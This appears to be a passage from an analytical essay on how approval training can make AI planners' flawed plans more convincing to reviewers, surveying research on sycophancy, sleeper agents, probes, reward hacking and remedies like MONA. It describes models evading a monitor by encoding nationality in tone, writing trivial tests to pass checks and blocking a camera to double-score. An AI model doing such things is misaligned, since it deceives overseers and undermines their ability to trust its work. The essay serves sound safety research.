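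Participants judged 88% of plans correctly when the language model's plans came with explanations. The explanations stated whether each plan was correct, and participants read them before judging, so the result is weak evidence about explanations in general. Explanations from a planner arguing for its own plan would be less helpful.

In another condition, participants could have the model rewrite the plan from any line they chose. Their average trust was 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the model without revisions, but the share of correct verdicts fell from 76% to 69%. The study was small, and neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed that a revised plan had been corrected, although the same model wrote both versions. They warn that training on human feedback could likewise make plans more appealing without making them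 more correct.

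## Convincing errors without intent to deceive

Several different faults can produce the same convincing mistake, and most involve no intent to deceive. If the hospital carries out the Friday-night plan, it loses the allergy data whatever led the planner to propose it, but the right response depends on the cause. A planner that lacks information about the allergy formats needs to be given it, while one that has that information and conceals the problem might also conceal it from the next check.

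### Four faults that produce the same plan

The simplest is *random error*. The planner doesn't know that the two systems store allergies differently, and its mistakes are unrelated to what reviewers notice, so some of its flawed plans look fine and others look terrible.

In *selected error*, the planner is no more aware of its mistakes, but training has removed the ones that reviewers caught. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a stick insect, whose body fools predators although the insect isn't trying to make them believe anything. The deceptive inflation described in the previous sections can arise through selected error.

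A planner shows *indifference to truth* if it has information about whether the allergy data will survive the migration, but promises a safe migration regardless of that information. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this kind of speech bullshit and distinguished it from lying.

*Exploitation* is the only case in which the planner represents what the reviewer is likely to miss and writes the plan accordingly. Smith and colleagues compare this to a bluff in poker, which depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe.

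Selected errors can fool a reviewer as well as exploitation can, because the reviewer's verdict depends only on the plan. Once training has removed the flaws that reviewers catch, most of the remaining flaws are ones they miss, even though the planner has learned no new kinds of error. A planner that deliberately chose such flaws would do no better with the same reviewers, and might do worse at first, because it would have to guess what they miss, while training uses their actual verdicts. It would have an advantage with an unfamiliar reviewer, because it could adapt to them.

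Training can't distinguish these faults either. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes reinforcement learning as strengthening whatever internal patterns led to rewarded behavior. A habit of adding record counts, a desire for high ratings and a long-term goal that requires people's trust could all lead to the same plan and so earn the same reward. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that different motives can produce nearly identical behavior in training but radically different results in deployment.

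### Observations that would separate them

The table shows what one would expect to see in a planner after approval training.

| Fault | Are flaws concentrated where reviewers don't look? | Does the plan contradict the planner's own information? | Does the plan change with the planner's beliefs about the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | No | No | No |
| Selected error | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
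| Indifference to truth | Often | Often | No |
| Exploitation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column is the most informative and the hardest to test. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door, gets let out and then plays in the garden. The owner thought it needed the toilet, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly skeptical, it probably isn't reasoning about what the owner believes.

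The hospital could likewise tell its planner that a database engineer will spend a week reviewing the plan, and see whether the plan then includes the allergy conversion. But a change in the plan wouldn't prove that the planner was exploiting its reviewer. The models that Williams and colleagues trained learned to treat vulnerable users differently, which a learned response to a cue would be enough to explain. A better test would give the planner facts about the reviewer that were absent from training, such as that she always checks allergies but never checks drug doses, and see whether the flaws move to the doses.

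A model can learn to evade a monitor without intending to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarize loan applications under a reward that favored some nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model began describing applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. Because the training was so narrow, Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model had only acquired a habit of writing more harshly about some nationalities than that it had planned the evasion.

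The closest thing to this test on current models is a study of sycophancy, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026). It tested two frontier models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic on multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly, adding a user's claim that a particular wrong option was right. Some prompts said that the user would see the answer and might respond, while others said that only an independent grader would see it. The user's claim pulled the models towards the wrong option by about the same amount in both cases. If the models were agreeing to please the user, one would expect a stronger pull when the user would see the answer.

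The same study found that models followed a false claim far more often when the prompt attributed it to a credible outside source than when the user made it. The researchers therefore see factual sycophancy as giving too much weight to information in the prompt. A planner that accepts the hospital's mistaken brief may be doing the same by treating the manager's statement as evidence about the databases. Making the planner less willing to accept such statements would also make it reject some correct ones. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's position 78% of the time and a credible source's position 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so only 21% and 27% of the time, even though half of the suggestions were correct.

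The audience test has two limitations. Every prompt said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have suppressed any attempt to win approval. Also, a model once rewarded with approval for agreeing could keep agreeing out of habit when no user is watching. The result is therefore evidence against exploitation, but it does little to show whether training on approval created the habit.

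### The probe test

Another approach is to look inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as input. Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe could recognize the wrong programs their model wrote after RLHF, which reviewers had accepted more often than the wrong programs it wrote before.

They started from a method that had worked on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The method compares the model's activations when it answers "yes" and when it answers "no" to whether it is a helpful AI. The difference gives a direction, and the probe scores each program by how far the model's activations on it point in that direction. On the sleeper agent, the method reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a detector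 ranks a random bad example above a random good one, so guessing gives 50%.

Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method by training a small neural network on the activations and searching over layers and training settings. Even the best version did little better than guessing on their own model. They concluded that misleading behavior that emerges naturally can differ inherently from behavior that researchers induce on purpose, and that a detector that works on one may not work on the other.

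The practical advice seems right, but the result has several possible explanations. The simplest is that the model didn't represent its wrong programs as wrong. It could solve only about a third of these problems, and a program that handled the easy inputs and failed on the rest may have been its best attempt. As Smith and colleagues point out, a detector of known falsehoods can't be expected to flag an honest mistake. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) addresses this by asking each question five times under normal conditions and discarding those that the model doesn't answer correctly, which leaves only questions whose answers the model has shown it knows. Without a similar filter, we can't tell from a probe's failure whether the model hid its errors well or was unaware of them.

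The sleeper agent may also have been unusually easy for the probe to detect. Its trigger switches it between two ways of writing code, and the probe may have detected that switch. Smith and colleagues question whether such a model is deceiving anyone or only carrying out a conditioned reflex. The RLHF model had no trigger and presumably wrote its correct and incorrect programs similarly.

Alternatively, the relevant signal may exist in a form that this probe couldn't read. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that one 12-billion-parameter model represented sycophancy about facts and about opinions in a fairly unified way, while an 8-billion-parameter model from another developer represented them more distinctly. A detector built for one model may therefore fail on another. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) looked only at cases where a probe indicated that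 the model represented the user's claim as false. Even in those cases, its measure for detecting when the model would agree with the user had an average AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.74.

There is evidence that models sometimes do detect an error and go along with it anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied twelve open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, many of the attention heads (components that move information between parts of a text) that responded most to false statements also responded most when a user asserted something false. Silencing these shared heads in a 2-billion-parameter model raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed (69% before, 70% after). The error signal in these heads seems to help the model resist pressure, and something else outweighs that signal when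 the model agrees anyway.

Pandey uses "lying" only for this kind of internal signal and makes no claim about intent. The experiments also used trivia questions, whose answers a model may well know. A planner is much less likely to know already whether a conversion script will lose data from a particular hospital's database, so the signal could easily be missing.

### An index of indifference

*Machine Bullshit* avoids some of this uncertainty by giving the model the relevant facts. In its simulated shop, an AI assistant sees some or all of the products' features, while the customer sees only the prices. The customer asks for a particular feature, and the researchers varied the assistant's information about that feature of the cheapest product. The table shows the claims an 8-billion-parameter Llama model made about the feature before and after RLHF for user satisfaction.

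| What the assistant knew | Said the product had it | Said it was unknown | Said the product lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Random error can't explain the bottom row. The assistant had the correct information and usually reported it before training, but afterwards it told most customers the opposite. Its answers still depended partly on the facts, since it claimed the feature about 30 percentage points more often when the product had it than when it didn't. Before training, the gap was 76 points.

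To measure this, the paper defines a Bullshit Index. Let $p$ be the probability the model gives to a statement when asked about it in a multiple-choice question, and let $y$ be 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. With $r$ for the correlation between the two,

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

A model scores close to 0 if it always says what it believes or always says the opposite, because in both cases its claims depend on its beliefs. It scores 1 if its claims are unrelated to its beliefs.

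Suppose the hospital's planner gives half of its plans a 90% chance of preserving the allergies and the other half a 10% chance. If it calls 90% of the first group safe and 70% of the second, the correlation is 0.25 and the index is 0.75. In the experiment, RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). *Machine Bullshit* concludes that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

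The index is less able to distinguish indifference from exploitation. A planner that calls every plan safe because it has learned that reviewers like to hear this would also make claims that don't depend on its beliefs. The index identifies liars only if they consistently reverse the truth, and a salesman who lies about bad products has no reason to lie about good ones. The shop results therefore fit both a model that learned to say yes and one that says yes in order to make a sale. The experiment didn't vary what the assistant believed about the customer, which would have helped to tell the two apart.

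Some of the change was in how the assistant used true statements. The researchers estimated how much different kinds of misleading language reduced the value people got from their purchases. The harm from true but misleading statements nearly doubled after RLHF, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the paper's scale, while the harm from unsupported claims stayed about the same. A migration plan would be misleading in the same way if it truthfully reported matching record counts but left out the allergy formats, and a reviewer who checked each statement would find nothing false.

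### An agent that wants approval

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that one way of designing AI planners makes them almost certain to exploit errors in how their plans are graded. Suppose a developer wants plans that produce diamonds, and builds an actor to propose plans and a grader to predict how many diamonds each plan will yield. If the developer successfully trains the actor to pursue high grades, its goal is high grades rather than diamonds. A flawed plan that gets a high grade by mistake serves that goal as well as a plan that works, and if the grader's errors can give a flawed plan an enormous grade, that plan serves the goal better. The actor is therefore searching for the grader's mistakes.

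Turner illustrates this with a mother who could make her son care either about working hard or about doing what she would judge to be hard work. At first, he studies with either motive. But if he cares about her judgment, he gradually learns how she makes it. If she has a crush on his gym teacher and so rates time spent near the teacher too highly, he will spend more time there and less on his schoolwork. If he cares about working hard, he has no reason to look for such errors. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat smarter than the actor.

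Turner's argument is about what an agent is trying to achieve, which he explicitly separates from how it was trained. A developer can use a grader to reward a planner without the planner aiming for high grades. Rewards strengthen the habits of thought that led to them, and those habits might include checking data formats, writing neat timetables or aiming for a good grade. Similarly, someone who considers three ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an estimate of fun to choose, without trying to maximize that estimate.

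Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed that developers should give up on such designs. He argued in part that a grader only has to be robust enough that the particular agent it grades can't find and exploit its errors. It doesn't have to be right about every possible plan. The hospital's reviewers would therefore only need to catch the flaws its planner can produce. This standard is much lower than perfection, though it rises as the planner improves.

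Shah also argued that trying to give an agent the right values directly can go wrong similarly. The mother might accidentally produce a son who values difficult work, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. A developer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards the plan that made them may teach the agent to value pictures. Turner replied that values needn't be perfect, because an agent with slightly wrong values doesn't go looking for the flaws in them. Shah answered that an agent would pursue the wrong values just as hard as the right ones.

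Both have a point in the hospital case. If reviewers keep approving plans in which the record counts match, the planner may come to value matching counts and sincerely pursue them while losing the allergy data. This could happen even if the planner had no desire for approval. But such a planner would have no reason to conceal the format problem and might answer honestly if a new reviewer asked about it, whereas a planner that wanted approval would have a reason to prepare for the question.

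### What applies to current models

Part of Turner's argument applies to any system that generates many plans and keeps the one with the highest score, even if the planner has no motives, because selecting this way favors overrated plans (the optimizer's curse). Turner accepts that the curse comes in degrees and is mild for someone choosing among a few research directions. Picking the best of 100 ordinary migration plans is riskier, but much less risky than searching every plan that could be written, since some of those would exploit the reviewer's particular weaknesses. Shah responded that considering only a few plans isn't safe in itself, because the safety depends on how the system came up with them. A planner trained with RLHF may offer the hospital only one plan, but thousands of earlier verdicts have shaped how it came up with that plan.

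The stronger claim, about agents that want high grades, fits current models less well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that language models are still far from maximizing reward, and that the text they first learned from strongly influences their behavior. Many probably finish training without learning exploits that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. This may be changing, since Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that misaligned behavior, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembles a drive to do well in training and evaluations. A planner with that drive would be close to the one Turner describes.

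Shah's standard for graders is the easiest part of the exchange to test today, by measuring how many of a planner's flawed plans its reviewers accept. The result applies only to that planner and those reviewers, and further training against the same reviewers can change it, as it did for the AI judges described earlier.

Smith and colleagues suggest that developers can deal with faults like sycophancy using the ordinary tools of measuring the behavior and adjusting the training, whereas a strategic deceiver might behave well whenever anyone was measuring. That is a good reason to worry more about exploitation. But errors that approval training selects for are harder to measure than flattery because, as Wen and colleagues point out, developers who spot-check a model's outputs can miss the same mistakes as its reviewers.

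## Changing what is rewarded and how plans are reviewed

A developer who can't measure the flaws that reviewers miss can still change how much reward the planner gets for them, or change how people review plans so that they miss fewer. Two remedies described earlier are narrow. A penalty on agreement addresses only sycophancy, and stopping training early requires a stronger grader to determine when to stop. Other remedies aim to do more, but nearly all still depend on someone's approval at some point.

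### Rating a plan after seeing how it turns out

The hospital's reviewer rates the Friday-night plan by what she expects to happen, which depends partly on how the plan is worded. Claiming that the record counts will reveal any loss can raise her rating without protecting any allergy entries. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting the rating after the evaluator has seen the result. Because waiting for real results is slow and can hurt people, they use a language model to simulate the results.

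This approach was tested on chatbots that advise customers. The chatbot gives its advice, the customer decides what to buy, and a "world model" simulates what the customer ends up with. The evaluator rates the service only after this simulation. The world model can work without access to the conversation, so its prediction may be wrong, but the chatbot's claims can't cause the error.

In the main experiment, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. When training used immediate ratings, the ratings rose while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. When training used ratings given after the simulated outcome, both the ratings and the true value rose.

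Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with help from one of two versions of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They all rated the chatbot. Those who had bought something then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the chatbot again and chose whether to return the product. The true value was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1, depending on price, for buying a product that met it.

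| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is worrying because people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought. The study doesn't report false acceptances directly, but we can estimate them from the averages and standard deviations because each person's value is −1, 0 or a positive number up to 1. About half of the people advised by the first chatbot must have bought a product that lacked what they needed, compared with roughly 6 to 15% of those advised by the second.

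That is a large improvement, but I would expect a smaller one for plans.

In the shop, the chatbot's advice can't change a television's resolution, so the world model makes the same errors whatever the advice. A plan, however, determines what the world model has to simulate. If both hospital systems store allergies in the same format in the simulation, the Friday-night plan will succeed there, and the reviewer will approve it with more confidence than before. Training could then favor plans that work only in the simulator. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage processes may need something more adaptive than a simple query to a model.

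Rewarding real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors, but those outcomes can arrive late. A missing allergy might be discovered only months later, when a doctor prescribes penicillin. The hospital would also never learn how the plans it rejected would have turned out.

### Rewarding each step by a forecast

Outcomes are a poor guide if the planner can influence how people measure them. In the hospital's trial run, the conversion script discards error messages, so the log shows no errors and the reviewer approves it. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the script with the later approval, which makes the planner more likely to discard errors again.

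Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this a multi-step reward hack, in which at least two steps are needed to earn the undeserved reward and neither is enough alone. Their method is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). It stops later rewards from counting towards earlier steps and instead has an overseer forecast how useful each step will be. At step $i$, the two methods maximize

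$$\text{ordinary: } \; r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \; r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast. Take an invented case in which the reviewer first reads the script and later rates the log, with $\gamma = 1$ and no other rewards.

| Script | Forecast on reading the script | Later rating of the log | Ordinary total | MONA reward for the script |
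|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps error messages | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Discards error messages | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training favors discarding the errors, while MONA favors keeping them. The reviewer doesn't have to foresee the misleading log; she only has to mildly dislike discarding errors. But MONA relies on her approval, so her mistakes affect the training too. If she likes shorter scripts and gives the second one 0.6, MONA also favors discarding the errors.

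Farquhar and colleagues use a causal model of incentives to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but still has an incentive to control the approval it gets now, for example by making a rater think an action will turn out well.

They tested the method in three small settings. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, for instance by giving them all the same answer. Its programs passed them and did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA and exactly the same supervision, the measured reward was lower but the programs did better on the held-back tests. (The researchers had prompted the model to be a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement,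 so its behavior may not be typical.)

The second setting was the loan task described earlier, in which a model learned to convey applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries. MONA reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application no longer affected the decision. In one run of the ordinary method, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. This is further evidence that the model wasn't planning to evade the monitor.

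In the third, an agent in a grid world could block a camera to score twice for a task it should have done once. It became more likely to do this as training took more future steps into account. Forecasts didn't need to be perfect, but when they were very noisy, training had to take more future steps into account for the agent to do the task well.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as sycophancy, an example Farquhar and colleagues give. A written plan that a reviewer approves before anything happens is also a single step, so MONA would not have prevented the Friday-night plan. It is more relevant to an agent that carries out a migration in stages. An agent trained with MONA also can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. In January 2025, the researchers thought that current systems probably didn't need MONA.

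### Should the reviewer see the outcome?

Liang and colleagues want evaluators to give hindsight feedback, rating only after they see what happened. Farquhar and colleagues criticize hindsight feedback by name in the MONA paper, because they want approval not to depend on what happened.

Its main evidence is a variation on the loan task. The researchers passed each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-making model and used the resulting decision's score as the approval, instead of asking a rater to judge the summary. The hack came back, with the agent again putting nationality into the tone of its summaries and the frozen model using it to make decisions. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that developers should use forecasts and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as giving overseers better tools.

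In the shopping study, judgments made before the outcome taught the chatbot to mislead people, so that advice can go wrong when overseers don't have better tools. Which risk is greater depends on whether the planner can affect the evidence of success. If the planner only writes a document, and hospital staff run it on a test copy of the database and check the result themselves, showing reviewers the outcome should help. If the planner also writes the script that produces the log, a rating based on the log rewards whatever makes the log look good. The hospital could have pharmacists compare a random sample of patients' allergies in the old and new systems, which would be much harder for a script to influence than its own log.

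### Plans that a weaker checker can follow

Another approach is to reward plans for being easy to check. The experiment on school mathematics described earlier mainly tested this idea. Kirchner and colleagues repeatedly trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions were correct. They also trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" one to write wrong solutions that fooled it. The sneaky model's solutions gave the verifier practice at catching errors.

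During training, the helpful model solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful model's solutions, even though the training had used only the small verifier's verdicts. The sneaky model's solutions became harder to judge, so a reviewer would need to know which kind of model had written a solution.

For the hospital, an easily checkable plan might list every field, its format in each system and the rule for converting it. A weaker checker could then compare the allergy formats without understanding the whole migration. But training with this method requires knowing which solutions are correct, both to teach the verifier and to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. That information is available for school mathematics but mostly not for migration plans. If reviewers' verdicts replaced correct answers, the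 verifier would learn to accept the Friday-night plan, and the helpful model would learn to write it more clearly.

### Adding a critic

A reviewer who misses the allergy problem when reading the plan alone might recognize it at once if someone pointed it out. An AI critic reads a plan and lists possible flaws. In a debate, one AI system defends the plan, another attacks it, and the reviewer decides which is right. Both methods help reviewers who are short of time, because looking up one field in the vendor's manual is much faster than searching the whole plan for mistakes.

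The invented planner from earlier whose flaws had become harder to spot can illustrate what a critic would need to achieve. In each case below, the critic halves the number of flawed plans that reviewers accept.

| Critic's effect | Sound plans accepted | Flawed plans accepted | False acceptance rate | Flawed share of accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 48 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 60% | 33% |
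| No false alarms | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 30% | 20% |
| Also sinks a quarter of the sound plans | 36 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 30% | 25% |
| Also sinks half of the sound plans | 24 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 30% | 33% |

The critic in the last row can't tell sound plans from flawed ones. It still halves the false acceptance rate, because it persuades reviewers to reject half of the plans they would otherwise have accepted, whether sound or flawed. The plans they still accept are no safer than before. A trial of AI critics should therefore also report how often reviewers reject sound plans.

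A critic may also lack the information needed to find the flaw, such as how a retired doctor entered some of the records. If a developer rewards the critic when reviewers accept its objections, a persuasive false objection gets the same reward as a true one. If the developer then trains the planner on plans that survive the critic, the remaining flaws will increasingly be ones that both the critic and the reviewer miss.

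In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much reviewers gain from hearing objections, with other people acting as critics. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They first scored each proposal alone, in about six minutes, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

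| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not make the researchers agree more with the other pair. Only judgments that a researcher was strongly confident in after discussion clearly beat chance, and these were less than a fifth of the total. A hospital could likewise have two reviewers discuss each plan and approve only those they felt sure about, but it would have to send most plans back for more work.

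The transcripts show why discussion helps with some disagreements and not others. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a colleague can quickly correct. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalize, which discussion can't settle. Nobody carried out the proposals, so even the judgments researchers agreed on may still be wrong.

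### AI graders in place of people

An AI grader doesn't get tired and can spend as long on the thousandth plan as on the first. Earlier experiments showed that training can teach a model to fool such graders. TASTE examines whether these graders' judgments match experts' in the first place.

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the best AI model, but it needed its maximum reasoning effort to reach 60% and scored 48% at low effort. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both at the frontier on general agentic benchmarks. The comparison is a little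 unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and each model judged alone.

The models' mistakes were partly systematic, so they would not cancel out over many comparisons. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated preference by as much as 25 percentage points, but a developer can correct this by averaging over both orders. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the prompt, even though they were instructed not to focus on this, and that bias is harder to correct. It drove their reasoning in 42% of cases when both proposals answered the same prompt, compared with 5% when the prompts differed.

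The habit matters because grading a planner usually means comparing several plans for the same request. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different prompts. Its overall rate was 60%, which implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Researchers agreed with one another on those pairs 83% of the time. Eighteen pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but hiding the prompt improved the models' accuracy on them by 17 points, so the prompt seems to have misled the models. A hospital can't ignore its own brief when it grades plans, but a grader with this habit would favor plans that repeat what the brief says, including its mistake about the allergy format.

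A capable planner may also learn what such graders rate highly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing high ratings from AI graders, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

Models do much better when they are scored on results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and a fixed coding agent ran the experiments and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing power to match the best human expert's attempt on each task (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37). The two benchmarks test different skills, so the contrast doesn't show that opinions are a worse standard than results. But a model in TasteVal could run a bad experiment, see it fail and try another. A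 hospital can do the same with a test copy of its records, but it gets only one attempt with the real records.

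## How much a reviewer's approval should count

Before that attempt, the hospital has to decide how far to trust a plan that a reviewer has approved. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, answers this with two rates from earlier. These are $s$, the share of sound plans that reviewers accept, and $a$, the false acceptance rate:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{approved})}{P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{approved})} = \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{flawed})} \times \frac{s}{a}$$

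An approval multiplies the odds that a plan is sound by $s/a$, where $s$ is the probability that the reviewer approves a sound plan and $a$ is the probability that they approve a flawed one. For the users He and colleagues studied, this ratio was close to 1.

Suppose half of all plans are sound and reviewers accept 80% of the sound ones. Suppose also that training raises the share of flawed plans they accept from 29.6% to 47.9%, as in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues. Before training, approval multiplies the odds that a plan is sound by 2.7, so an approved plan has a 73% chance of being sound. After training, approval multiplies the odds by only 1.7, and the chance falls to 62.5%. Rejections also become less informative, because the chance that a rejected plan is sound rises from 22% to 28%.

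Training may also increase the share of sound plans. If $s$ stays the same, approved plans remain as reliable as before if the odds of a plan being sound grow by the same factor as false acceptance, here 1.6. The share of sound plans would have to rise from 50% to about 62%, which is a modest increase. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected run, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, which multiplies the odds by 2.7.

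Reviewers who hear that a planner has improved may check its plans less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test of an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that could check the figures in a draft against a company's accounts. In almost every review, it checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near the point where the costs stated in the instructions made checking worthwhile. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up the line exposing the error, so it missed errors because it didn't look. The test involved no people, but a busy hospital reviewer might make a similar calculation.

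### A second approval

If a second reviewer approves the plan and her mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, the odds that the plan is sound go up by the same factor again. With the rates after training, the chance rises from 62.5% to about 74%. If both reviewers always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 62.5%.

For cases in between, let $\rho$ be the correlation between two reviewers' verdicts on flawed plans. Both accept a flawed plan with probability

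$$a^2 + \rho\, a(1-a)$$

and the same formula with $s$ in place of $a$ applies to sound plans. Wen and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of $\rho$. Their reviewers' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether a program was correct. If reviewers had nothing in common except this, any two of them would have a correlation of about $0.49^2$, or 0.24. The actual figure was 0.63, which works out to a $\rho$ of about 0.5. With that value, a second approval raises the chance from 62.5% to only 67%.

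AI judges share errors as well. *SynthAVE* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes $n$ judges are worth when their errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

A panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although it still did better than any single judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges counted as 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Their average correlation, $\bar\rho$, was 0.39. At that correlation, the formula for effective votes never gives more than $1/\bar\rho$, or about 2.6, however many judges a developer adds. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

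Additional reviewers are more useful for finding flaws, because a single reviewer who spots the allergy problem can point it out to the rest. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 of the errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. The Friday-night plan has this kind of flaw, because it is missing a conversion step. The study didn't count false alarms, so it doesn't show how many sound passages the systems objected to.

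### Approval after several attempts

A flawed plan can eventually be approved if someone resubmits it unchanged to a new reviewer after each rejection. At the lower false acceptance rate of 29.6%, it has about an 83% chance of at least one approval in five independent reviews. The table shows how much a plan's review history matters if half of all plans are sound.

| What the hospital knows | Chance that the plan is sound |
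|---|---|
| The first reviewer approved it | 73% |
| One reviewer rejected it, then another approved it | 43% |
| Two rejected it, then a third approved it | 18% |
| Four rejected it, then a fifth approved it | 2% |
| At least one of up to five reviewers approved it, rejections unrecorded | 55% |

A plan with one rejection and one approval is less likely to be sound than a plan nobody has reviewed. A hospital that files only the final approval would have the same form for every row, and might assume each plan has a 73% chance of being sound. Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes, so fewer than 83% of flawed plans would get through repeated reviews, and an earlier rejection would be weaker evidence of a flaw than it is here.

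The planner usually revises the plan between attempts. The revision can correct the plan's flaws, or it can change only what the reviewer objected to. Approval training does the latter on a larger scale.

If each rejected plan is instead replaced with a completely new one, and every new plan has a 50% chance of being sound, the first to pass has the usual 73% chance of being sound, however many came before it. But Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that more attempts can't lower a checker's false acceptance rate, so they can't raise accuracy past a ceiling. When they counted the harm from wrong answers that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten. The ceiling is lowest for hard requests. If only 10% of the plans for some migration are sound, an approved one has a 23% chance of being sound. Such requests also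 tend to need the most attempts.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated checker that reviews its coding agent's actions. If the checker refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and calls in a person. The checker never sees the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't lead it to approve a bad action.

### How often people approve

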